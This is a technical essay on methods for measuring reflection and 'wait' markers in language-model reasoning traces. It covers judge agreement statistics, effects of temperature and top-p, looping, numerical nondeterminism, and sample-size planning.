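Researchers usually validate a judge by how well it agrees with other labels. Raw agreement is misleading for rare events. If two labellers each said "shift" for a random 3% of traces, they would still agree on 0.97² + 0.03², or 94%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses the label "shift". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro gave GPT-4o five wordings of its instructions, the labels agreed in 98.3% to 98.8% of cases, but the average kappa was only 0.73.

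They also compared GPT-4o with six volunteers on 20 traces.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the human majority | 90% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o and individual people | 76% | 0.51 |
| Pairs of people | 70% | 0.42 |

The volunteers disagreed with each other in 30% of cases, so human labels are not a fixed standard either. Their instructions also differed somewhat from GPT-4o's. The volunteers were to mark only a real change of strategy, while GPT-4o could also count the correction of a hypothesis or a contradiction.

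Twenty traces are too few to establish how good the judge is. Agreement on 18 of 20 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 70% to 97%. The traces also can't have been typical, because 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.79 only if chance agreement is about 51%, which means that roughly a third to two thirds of the labels were "shift". The test therefore had about ten traces without a shift, far too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 5%.

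Kou and colleagues show how much error a judge with respectable agreement can introduce. Their panel labelled 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and a late checkpoint of its RL-Zero training, without knowing the judges' labels. To estimate the share of sentences that revise something, the researchers weighted each sentence by how common its kind was, because the sample overrepresented some kinds.

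| Labels | Base model | Late checkpoint | Kappa with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |

The panel's labels show revisions becoming much more common during training, while Qwen2.5-7B's show them becoming half as common. The two judges' kappas are close, but kappa weights all 60 sentences equally, whereas a wrong label on a sentence that represents many others can change the estimated rate substantially. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's error came from labelling too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. An error of the same size at both checkpoints would not have reversed the trend.

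The panel's figure for the late checkpoint is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 36.0%. The panel members also agreed on each label through discussion, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed working alone. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, although the interval lies well above the base model's 1.3%.

A fixed correction for the judge wouldn't solve the problem, because it found too many revisions in one kind of text and too few in another. In a separate test on 40 passages that followed an inserted word, the same judge, Qwen2.5-7B, found only 26.8% of the revisions that the panel had labelled. A validation sample therefore needs to include every model, checkpoint and prompt that the study will compare.

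### Reflections that confirm and reflections that correct

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) count the text between two successive answers in a trace as one reflection, so they don't have to judge whether a passage sounds like reflection. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, marked every line that gave a possible answer to the problem, and a program checked whether each answer was correct.

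A reflection is confirmatory if it leaves the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong, and corrective if it changes a wrong answer to a correct one. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another or a correct answer with a wrong one.

The share of corrections is low partly because the models' answers were often already correct. A better measure of the ability to correct is the probability that the next answer is correct when the current one is wrong. Kang and colleagues report that this probability was between 3.6% and 5.9% for two small models they fine-tuned on reasoning traces, so even wrong answers were rarely corrected.

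Human readers accepted 94% of 426 extracted answers in 100 traces. This shows that the extractor rarely marks a line wrongly, but it doesn't measure how many answers the extractor misses. The definition also leaves out everything before the first answer. In the invented trace, the switch from listing to counting comes before the total of 53, so it would not count as a reflection.

This omission affects one of their more surprising findings, that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. On hard problems, the first answer comes later in the trace, and any wrong turns and restarts before it are not counted. The finding may hold only for reflection after a first answer. The 90% figure also describes only what models do once they have an answer.

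### When false positives outnumber real cases

Suppose 20 of 1,000 traces contain a real change of strategy, and a detector finds 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the other traces. It will flag 18 real cases and 49 false ones, so the measured rate is 6.7% instead of 2%, and nearly three quarters of the flagged traces are mistakes. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the detector would flag 36 real cases and 48 false ones, and the measured rate would rise only from 6.7% to 8.4%.

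If the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f are known, the true rate r can be recovered from the measured rate m:

r = (m − f) / (h − f)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. If the false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same measurement would imply a true rate of 0.8%. For rare behaviours, a small error in f changes the estimate more than a fairly large error in h, so it is worth spending most of the labelling effort on traces that the detector should reject.

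### Separating detector error from sampling variation

When two runs of a prompt get different labels, either the model behaved differently or the detector was inconsistent. To separate these causes, we can label the same trace twice, then label two traces from the same prompt.

Let q be the probability that the detector says "yes" to a particular trace. Two independent labels of that trace differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Call the average of this over all traces D_same, and call the share of differing labels for two traces of the same prompt D_rerun. Then

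D_rerun − D_same = 2 × (variance of q among traces of the same prompt)

If the detector gives different labels to 4% of traces when it labels them twice, and to the two traces in 12% of pairs of reruns, then 4 of the 12 percentage points come from the detector and 8 from real differences between the traces.

The figures from d'Aliberti and Ribeiro suggest that the judge can cause a substantial share of the apparent variation between reruns. With a shift rate of 2.17%, two reruns can get different labels at most 2 × 0.0217 × 0.9783, or 4.2%, of the time. Rewording the instructions to the judge, GPT-4o, changed 1.2% to 1.7% of the labels on the same traces. If those rates apply across the study, the judge caused more than a quarter of the apparent variation.

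A judge run at temperature 0 will usually repeat its label, so the second labelling should use a reworded prompt or a different judge. This method still detects only inconsistency. A judge that makes the same mistake every time will have a D_same of zero, and only a comparison with human labels can reveal the mistake.

### What to fix before sampling

The word list or the judge's instructions should be final before anyone sees the results, since it is easy to find a list that gives the expected answer. Aneesh and colleagues finalized their phrases before testing any intervention. The list should specify spellings, whether "Wait, wait" counts once or twice, and whether the search covers the final answer as well as the reasoning trace. Different behaviours need separate lists. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked backtracking, self-verification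 and strategy switching separately. They found that self-verification in correct responses increased as performance recovered during training, while excessive exploration later declined.

The unit of counting also needs to suit the expected change. Qwen3-8B, the starting point for the chemistry model, already used a backtracking phrase in every trace, so the share of traces containing one could not rise.

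Researchers also need a rule for truncated traces, because these traces can reverse a result. Kou and colleagues sampled one fine-tuned model with two length limits and measured the rate of "wait" per 1,000 tokens.

| Length limit | Responses cut off | Rate in all responses | Rate in finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 tokens | 46.8% | 7.55 | 7.07 |
| 8,192 tokens | 23.1% | 9.13 | 6.32 |

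Raising the length limit increased the rate by 21% across all responses but lowered it by 11% among finished ones. Dropping unfinished responses doesn't stop the limit from affecting the rate, because the limit also determines which responses finish. It is safer to keep every trace, record whether it reached the limit, and report the rate both for all responses and for finished ones only. The detector should also read the whole trace. A cut-off of 4,096 characters, or roughly 700 words, removes little from a 750-token response but would discard about nine tenths of a typical Qwen3-8B trace on an AIME problem.

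## Choosing the temperature

Even with a fixed definition of reflection, the measured amount can depend heavily on the sampling temperature. Kou and colleagues sampled the final OLMo-3 RL-Zero model at two common settings. It wrote "wait" 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens at T = 1.0 and 76.5 times at T = 0.6. The increase at the lower temperature is surprising, because lowering the temperature favours the likeliest tokens and "wait" is usually not one of them. The effect of temperature on a single token choice is easy to calculate, but its effect on a whole trace can be quite different.

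### The effect at one boundary

Suppose the model is at a boundary where only two tokens are possible, "Wait" with score z_w and "So" with score z_s. By the softmax formula, the odds of "Wait" are exp((z_w − z_s) / T). At T = 1 they are exp(z_w − z_s), and raising that number to the power 1/T gives the odds at any other temperature:

odds at T = (odds at T = 1)^(1/T)

At T = 0.6, the odds are raised to the power 1/T, or 1.67. A trigger probability of 0.20 has odds of 0.25, which fall to 0.099, for a probability of 0.09. A trigger probability of 0.70 has odds of 2.33, which rise to 4.1, for a probability of 0.80.

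| T = 1 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.3 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1 |

Lowering the temperature pushes every probability away from 0.5, so a greedy run can't estimate a trigger probability. It only shows which of the two tokens is more likely.

Lowering the temperature can raise or lower the average number of reflections. If a model has a 0.05 probability of reflecting at each of 40 boundaries at T = 1, the average falls from 2 to 0.3 at T = 0.6. If the probability is instead 0.70 at three boundaries and zero elsewhere, the average rises from 2.1 to 2.4. Two models with nearly the same average at one temperature can therefore have very different averages at another.

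In practice the model chooses among more than two tokens, and the rule then holds for each pair of tokens but not for "Wait" against all the others combined. Suppose that at T = 1 "Wait" has a probability of 0.30 and seven tokens that carry on with the reasoning have 0.10 each, so the model carries on 70% of the time. At T = 0.6 the probability of "Wait" rises to 0.47, and greedy decoding always picks it. Conversely, if "Wait", "Hmm" and "But" can each open a reflection and have 0.20 each, and "So" has the remaining 0.40, the chance of reflecting falls from 0.60 at T = 1 to 0.49 at T = 0.6 and to 0 under greedy decoding. Temperature acts on individual tokens, so its effect on a behaviour depends on how many tokens can start that behaviour and how many can start the alternatives.

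### How top-p can remove a marker

Top-p sampling can stop a rare marker from ever being sampled. Suppose the next word is "So" with probability 0.60, "Then" with 0.25, "Now" with 0.11 and "Wait" with 0.04. With a top-p of 0.95, the software discards "Wait" because the first three words reach 0.96. In traces with 40 such positions, top-p would reduce the share with a "Wait" at one of them from about 80% to zero.

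Whether the software keeps the marker depends on the marker's rank as well as its probability. If "So" had a probability of 0.92, "Wait" had 0.04 and several rarer words shared the rest, the software would keep "Wait" because "So" alone would fall short of 0.95.

Temperature and top-p together remove more than either does alone. When the software applies the temperature first, T = 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 eliminates any marker whose probability in a two-way choice is below about 14.5% at T = 1. Kou and colleagues used this combination for QwQ-32B, OLMo-3 Think and other reasoning models because it came with the models' releases. For DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, they used the release's top-p of 0.7, which eliminates anything below 30% in a two-way choice. Because top-p may have removed the word "wait", that model's rate of about zero is weaker evidence that the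 word is absent than the same rate without top-p would be, though its base model lacks the word too.

A model that stops writing "Wait" may still reflect using other phrases, such as "Let me check that". The word "Let" also begins sentences like "Let x be the number of apples", so it may be common enough to still be sampled.

### Why whole traces need not follow the rule

Each choice changes the text on which later choices depend. The invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 opened with a list, which the model later gave up. Suppose the model opens with a list 70% of the time and with counting 30% of the time, and later reflects with probability 0.80 after a list and 0.10 after counting. At T = 1, the share of traces with a reflection is

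0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.59

At T = 0.6, the model opens with a list 80% of the time, and the two reflection probabilities become 0.91 and 0.025. The share with reflection rises to 0.74. If counting had been the 70% opening instead, the share would have fallen from 0.31 to 0.20. The boundaries where the model might reflect are the same in both cases, and the only difference is which opening is more common.

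Higher temperatures could also add reflections by causing more mistakes. They make the model sample unlikely tokens more often, and some of those are wrong digits. In a test by Kou and colleagues, an arithmetic error multiplied the odds of a "wait" by about 8. Lower temperatures, by contrast, make the model repeat itself.

### The same model at two temperatures

The OLMo-3 result involves two models, the base and the final RL-Zero model, each sampled at two temperatures.

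| | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, T = 1.0 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, T = 0.6 | Responses at the length limit, T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.9 | 5.1 | 17.8% |
| Final RL-Zero model | 12.4 | 76.5 | 29.1% |

Reinforcement learning seems to have made "wait" two and a half times as common at T = 1.0 and fifteen times as common at T = 0.6. Most of that difference probably comes from looping, in which a model keeps repeating the same text. Suppose the responses that finished at T = 0.6 averaged 2,500 tokens and used "wait" as often as responses at T = 1.0. The responses that hit the 8,192-token limit would then need a "wait" about every eight tokens to bring the overall rate to 76.5. That is too frequent for ordinary reasoning but consistent with a model repeating a short phrase.

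The final model also has habits that make such a loop easy to enter. At T = 1.0, its sentences starting with "wait" average 6.1 words, compared with 11.8 for the base model. About 21% of its "wait"s continue a chain such as "Wait, wait", up from 12%. The base model's rate hardly changed at T = 0.6, even though nearly a fifth of its responses hit the limit, so long responses alone don't explain the jump. The most direct test would be to measure the rate among finished responses at T = 0.6.

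The temperature matters much less earlier in training. After 400 steps, the model wrote "wait" 1.58 times as often as its base at T = 1.0, and 1.55 times as often under greedy decoding. Because the word appears in greedy runs, it must sometimes be the most likely token. It is therefore fairly safe to claim that this recipe makes "wait" more common, but not to claim how large the increase is by the end of training, because that depends on the temperature.

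Kou and colleagues compare rates only within a series of checkpoints sampled at fixed settings. Comparisons across their series can mislead because the temperatures may differ. They sampled OLMo-3 Think at T = 0.6, where it writes 4.5 "wait"s per 1,000 tokens. They sampled RL-Zero at T = 1.0, where its rate is nearly three times as high. When both models are sampled at T = 0.6, RL-Zero's rate is 17 times OLMo-3 Think's.

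A small difference between temperatures may be due to the sampling seed rather than the temperature. General-Reasoner, the one exception among the 18 runs of reinforcement learning on bases without "wait", wrote the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens in the main test and 0.37 times at T = 0.6. But three other sampling seeds gave 0.14, 0.15 and 0.18, so the rate varied more between seeds than between the two temperatures.

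### Why cool models loop

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) is the most detailed study of looping. It tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1 and a limit of about 30,000 tokens. It counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times.

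All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looping became less common as the temperature rose. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose traces it had learned from, looped in 4%. Among the DeepSeek-R1 models distilled into Qwen, the smallest looped in 76% and the largest in 37%. Twenty greedy responses to the same problem are nearly identical, so these figures rest on about 60 independent cases rather than 1,200. Even so, the gap between OpenThinker3-1.5B and QwQ-32B is too large to be due to chance.

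Most of the models also looped more often on harder problems, with Phi-4-reasoning as the exception. The researchers ranked the problems in each 15-problem set by accuracy at T = 0.8 and compared the hardest five with the easiest five. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones.

If a student had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop about as often as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore blame errors in learning, and their Proposition 3.1 gives one way for such errors to cause loops. Suppose there are n kinds of situation, all equally common, and each has its own correct next step. In the training traces, the writer takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and otherwise does something easy that leads back to an earlier point, such as restating a fact. Now suppose the student can't tell the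 n situations apart. It has to use the same probabilities in all of them, q_0 for the easy action and q_1 to q_n for the n possible steps, and its average penalty in training is

L = −p log q_0 − ((1 − p) / n) × (log q_1 + … + log q_n)

The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies, as with the "Wait" that followed 5% of similar passages. The easy action has probability p, and the n possible steps share the remaining 1 − p equally, so each gets only (1 − p) / n.

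With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 0.7, so greedy decoding from the teacher always makes progress. The student assigns probability 0.7 / 5 = 0.14 to each of the five steps and 0.3 to the easy action, so greedy decoding from the student picks the easy action, returns to the same point and picks it again. This happens whenever n is greater than (1 − p) / p, which requires at least three indistinguishable steps at p = 0.3 and at least 20 at p = 0.05.

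The same numbers also give the effect of temperature. If the student's probabilities stay the same at every return, they are as follows.

| Temperature | Chance of the easy action | Average repeats before the student moves on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 408 |

Looping starts quite suddenly here as the temperature falls. There is little difference between T = 1 and T = 0.6, but at T = 0.1 the student is effectively stuck. Raising the temperature gets it out of the loop but doesn't teach it the correct step, which it still takes only 14% of the time at T = 1.

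Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training a small network on paths through a graph. Each walk begins at a start point and reaches a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. The network failed to learn which branch was right, and under greedy decoding it mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing a branch. When the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches too, the network did much better at T = 1, reaching the goal 72% of the time, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

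A second experiment produced loops even though no step was hard to learn. The training walks took a random branch and returned to the start if it was wrong. The network learned nearly equal probabilities for the five branches, but its small errors favoured the same branches at each return. Greedy decoding kept choosing those branches and reached the goal only 44% of the time. At every positive temperature tested, the network reached the goal about 99% of the time, and at T = 1 its walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature is therefore a good remedy only when the network's errors are small.

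In real traces, loops also reinforce themselves, with the model becoming more confident in a repetition the longer it lasts. The same effect appeared in the graph task when one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop. The network's probability of going back to the start climbed towards 1 as a loop went on.

A graph with five branches is much simpler than competition mathematics, and Pipis and colleagues admit that the match to real models is incomplete. In one suggestive test, they used a problem about pairing letters on which OpenThinker3-1.5B had got stuck, repeating that each word is a sorted pair. They gave its text up to the loop to its teacher, QwQ-32B, which continued under greedy decoding without looping and made substantial progress. The text did not force a loop, which fits the idea that the student had learned the wrong probabilities.

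Another of their examples shows a more troubling flaw in counting reflections. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, the same student made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated this several more times with the same mistake and contradiction. By most definitions every restart is backtracking, so a detector would find a lot of backtracking even though the model had only one idea and kept returning to it.

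### Reflection rates across temperatures

Direct measurements of reflection at several temperatures show no common trend. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro applied their cue list and GPT-4o judge to traces from the models they trained and from two outside models. The table gives the percentage of traces with a shift in reasoning.

| Model and task | T = 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 4.70 | 5.17 | 5.10 | 4.85 | 5.10 |
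| GPT-4o, mathematics | 4.40 | 2.02 | 2.17 | 1.45 | 3.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1, crosswords | 1.54 | 1.63 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o, crosswords | 6.63 | 6.35 | 6.44 | 7.31 | 2.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 1.87 | 1.85 | 4.70 | 2.17 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 2.54 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.37 | – |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 2.42 | 5.71 | 5.58 | 6.54 | – |

As the temperature rises, DeepSeek-R1's rate on mathematics stays flat, while GPT-4o's falls by two thirds and then more than doubles. On crosswords, GPT-4o's rate is steady up to T = 0.7 and drops at T = 1.

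The first two columns should be close, because T = 0.05 is almost greedy. With the top-p of 0.95 used for the trained models, a two-way choice at T = 0.05 stays random only if the likelier token is less than 1.16 times as likely as the other at T = 1. Yet the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell by two thirds and the rate for Llama 3.1-8B more than doubled. Temperature is unlikely to explain both changes. They might be due to differences in how the researchers generated or labelled each batch, or to chance. The eight greedy responses to each problem are nearly identical, which leaves more room for chance than the number of traces suggests. GPT-4o's 176 shifts in 4,000 greedy mathematics traces, for example, could come from as few as 22 problems.

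So I would not read much into any single row. The flat row for DeepSeek-R1 could mean that temperature has little effect on its changes of strategy, at least in the short traces that the prompt asked for. It could also mean that the temperature setting never reached the model. I would rule this out in any such study by checking that repeated responses are nearly identical at T = 0 and differ at T = 1.

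The way a study counts reflections can by itself create a temperature effect. In their test of base models, Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question at ten temperatures, and counted a question as reflective if at least one response contained a reflection. Suppose every response has a 5% chance of containing one. With eight independent responses, 34% of questions would count as reflective. If a very low temperature made the eight responses identical, only 5% would. The count would rise with temperature even though the average response contained no more reflection.

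Trace length doesn't vary consistently with temperature either. In the graph task, the network's walks on the hard version were much shorter at higher temperatures because the loops disappeared. On an easier version with shorter branches, the network rarely looped, and its walks grew longer as the temperature rose because it occasionally sampled an unnecessary return to the start. Among the OpenThinker models, higher temperatures removed most of the looping, but the students' responses were still substantially longer than their teacher's. These changes in length will affect a count of reflections per trace, whatever happens to the trigger probability.

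### Which temperature to use

Measurements of a system that people use should be made at that system's own settings, including its top-p and length limit. For example, a company whose tutoring assistant runs at T = 0.3 learns little about how often the assistant reconsiders an answer by measuring it at T = 1.0. However, results obtained this way may not carry over to other settings.

The developer's recommended temperature is a sensible default for a general study of a model, because many people will run the model that way and the results will be comparable with published ones. But according to Pipis and colleagues, most developers recommend a fairly high temperature because it avoids looping, so a study at that setting alone can miss a serious weakness. Recommendations also differ between models, so comparing two models at their own recommended settings mixes the effects of model and temperature.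 Running both models at one shared temperature as well addresses this.

The advantage of sampling at T = 1 without top-p is that the samples come from the probabilities the network computed. A researcher who also records the scores can calculate the probabilities for any single choice at another temperature. Samples drawn with top-p are not enough on their own to recover the original probabilities, because a marker that top-p removed never appears in them.

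A sweep over several temperatures is the best test of a general claim, but it also takes the most compute. Running a subset of problems at, for example, T = 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 is often enough to show whether a result changes direction. It is better to keep top-p fixed during the sweep, ideally at 1, so that each step changes only the temperature. Greedy decoding is useful as a check for loops, but not as the only condition. To support a claim that one model reflects more than another, I would want the difference to have the same sign at every temperature where few traces loop, and I would treat its size as specific to each setting.

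At any temperature, a few looping traces can dominate an average. Suppose 95 of 100 traces have 10 "wait"s in 2,000 tokens, and the other five loop until they reach 8,192 tokens, with 1,000 "wait"s each. The pooled rate is about 26 per 1,000 tokens, and the median rate is 5. A large gap between the two is a good reason to read the longest traces.

Truncated traces end at exactly the length limit, usually without a final answer. Some are loops, and others are ordinary reasoning that needed more tokens. Raising the limit helps to separate them, because ordinary reasoning usually ends eventually and a loop usually doesn't. Searching for repeated text takes less compute, but the result depends on the threshold. A rule that requires 20 repeats of a 30-gram detects a looping three-word phrase in fewer than 90 words, but needs more than 1,900 words to detect a repeated 100-word paragraph. It misses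 loops in which the model restarts the same failed argument in different words.

Deleting the looping traces changes the set of problems being compared. Loops are more common on hard problems and at low temperatures, so the traces that remain at T = 0 come from easier problems than those that remain at T = 1, and a difference in reflection between the two temperatures may be due only to difficulty. It is safer to report the share of looping traces at each temperature and to compare reflection rates on problems where few traces loop at any temperature.

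## Choosing the number of runs and seeds

Runs of the same prompt differ even at a fixed temperature, and the number of runs a study needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. One run per problem can be enough to estimate an average over many problems, but measuring a modest change on a single problem can take hundreds of runs.

### What a seed fixes

A seed fixes the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens, but not the tokens' probabilities. Suppose the software picks "Wait" whenever the random number is below the word's probability of 0.3000, and the number is 0.2999. If a rounding difference lowers the probability to 0.2998, the same seed gives a different word, and the rest of the trace changes too.

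According to *Detent* (2026), which presents a system for running language models, an output depends on the prompt, the seed, the model, the hardware and software, some settings the operator chooses in advance, and the other requests the machine is processing at the time. People who run a model on their own machines can control all of these, but users of a commercial service usually can't. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) note in *ReasonBENCH* that most providers either offer no seed or don't guarantee the same output when their systems change. OpenAI offers a seed, but according to Joshi and colleagues it promises only "mostly consistent" results.

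The lack of a seed is a smaller problem than it seems, because estimating a frequency requires new random draws rather than repeats of the same ones. Saving every output with its date and model version is more important, as is alternating between the conditions being compared, so that an unannounced update to the model affects both.

If a seed can be set, each run should use a different one, because ten runs with the same seed may be ten copies of one run. Using the same seed in two conditions doesn't usefully match the runs, because once the texts differ by a token, the sampler applies the same random numbers to different probabilities.

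### Why greedy decoding still varies

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, but its output can still change because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the sum rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

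A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and on the batch, the group of requests it is processing together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the same batch often gives identical results, but a user's request lands in a different batch each time. In a demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. The outputs matched except in the batch of eight identical prompts, where the output differed at the 58th token. Sending requests one at a time doesn't remove every cause of variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) points out that servers often reuse stored work when two prompts begin the same way, which changes how many tokens the network processes at once.

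Rounding changes a greedy choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. They found that such near-ties are common in reasoning models. Long traces also give rounding more chances to change a choice. If it changed one choice in 10,000, two runs would differ 3% of the time for a 300-token answer, but 63% of the time for a 10,000-token trace.

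Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives standard deviations across the set-ups on the 2024 AIME problems.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 | Response length, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 |
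| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 119 |

The first two are reasoning models, and their responses could be 16 times as long as those of the other two. On a test of only 30 problems, 9.15 points is almost three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the first model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, because changes on individual problems largely averaged out. But the length of its response to a given problem still had a standard deviation of 2,774 tokens. The number of reflections in a single greedy trace probably varies a lot too, since a longer trace has more places where the model could reflect.

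Changing only the number format can also change the output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and task.

Computing in FP32 removes most of the variation but uses more resources. Another solution is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in a server's throughput when a single request in the batch needed this fixed order. *Detent* aims for the same guarantee at close to normal speed.

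Exact repeatability helps with finding bugs, but it doesn't make a trace typical. Joshi and colleagues distinguish reproducing the same text from reproducing the same frequencies, and a study of how often a model reflects requires reproducible frequencies. Greedy reruns can't provide those frequencies, because the runs differ only where rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

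### How many runs one prompt needs

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that k independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^k.

| True share | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% | under 0.01% |

A researcher who wants a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once needs 9 runs if it occurs in 30% of runs, 59 if it occurs in 5%, and 299 if it occurs in 1%.

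The same formula gives an upper limit when the behaviour never appears. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which k misses in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If a behaviour never occurs in ten runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is 26%, so it could still occur in about a quarter of all runs. With no occurrences, the bound is 45% after five runs, 9.5% after 30 and 3% after 100. When the number of runs, k, is large, the bound is close to 3/k.

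Measuring how often a behaviour occurs takes more runs than detecting that it occurs. The standard error of an observed share is √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the true frequency and k is the number of runs. For p = 0.30, it is 14.5 percentage points with ten runs and 4.6 with 100. A behaviour that appears in three of ten runs could have a true frequency anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% on one prompt requires about 350 runs in each condition.

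All of these figures assume independent runs, so it is worth checking for identical outputs before using them. Identical outputs can come from a repeated seed, greedy decoding or a provider that returns stored answers.

### More problems or more runs

Most studies are about many problems, and their estimates vary for two reasons. Some problems prompt more reflection than others, and runs of the same problem differ. Let p_i be the chance of a reflection in a run of problem i. The between-problem variance B is the variance of p_i across problems, and the within-problem variance W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i). With m problems and k runs of each, the standard error of the overall share is

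SE = √((B + W/k) / m)

More runs reduce only the second term, while more problems reduce both.

Suppose the overall share of runs with reflection is 30%. For a yes-or-no measure like this, B and W add up to 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, but the split can vary. If the model has a 30% chance of reflecting on each problem, all of the variance is within problems. If it always reflects on 30% of problems and never on the rest, all of the variance is between problems. In an intermediate case, the model has a 60% chance of reflecting on each of half the problems and never reflects on the others, so B = 0.09 and W = 0.12. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three ways to allocate 500 runs.

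| Design | All variance within problems | Intermediate case | All variance between problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 problems, 1 run each | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 problems, 5 runs each | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 20 problems, 25 runs each | 2.0 | 6.9 | 10.2 |

If adding a problem takes no resources beyond the runs themselves, running as many problems as possible once each is never worse than repeating problems. Repeating can be better when each new problem takes extra resources, for instance because someone has to write and check it. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives the best number of runs per problem as √(cW/B), where c is the number of runs that would take the same resources as adding a problem, W is the variance between runs on the same problem, and B is the variance between problems. In the intermediate case, with c = 12, this gives four runs per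 problem.

Sometimes there are no more problems to add. With the 30 AIME problems from one year, increasing the number of runs from one to ten would reduce the standard error in the intermediate case from 8.4 points to 5.8, and no number of runs could bring it below 5.5. These figures apply to a claim about competition problems in general. For a claim about those 30 problems alone, the differences between them aren't a source of error, so the standard error is √(W/(mk)), which is 6.3 points with one run per problem and 2.0 with ten.

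A common mistake is to treat all 300 traces as independent, which gives an error of 2.6 points. That is less than half the correct error for new problems and too large for the fixed set. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and found that the same mistake made intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide as they should be for those 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

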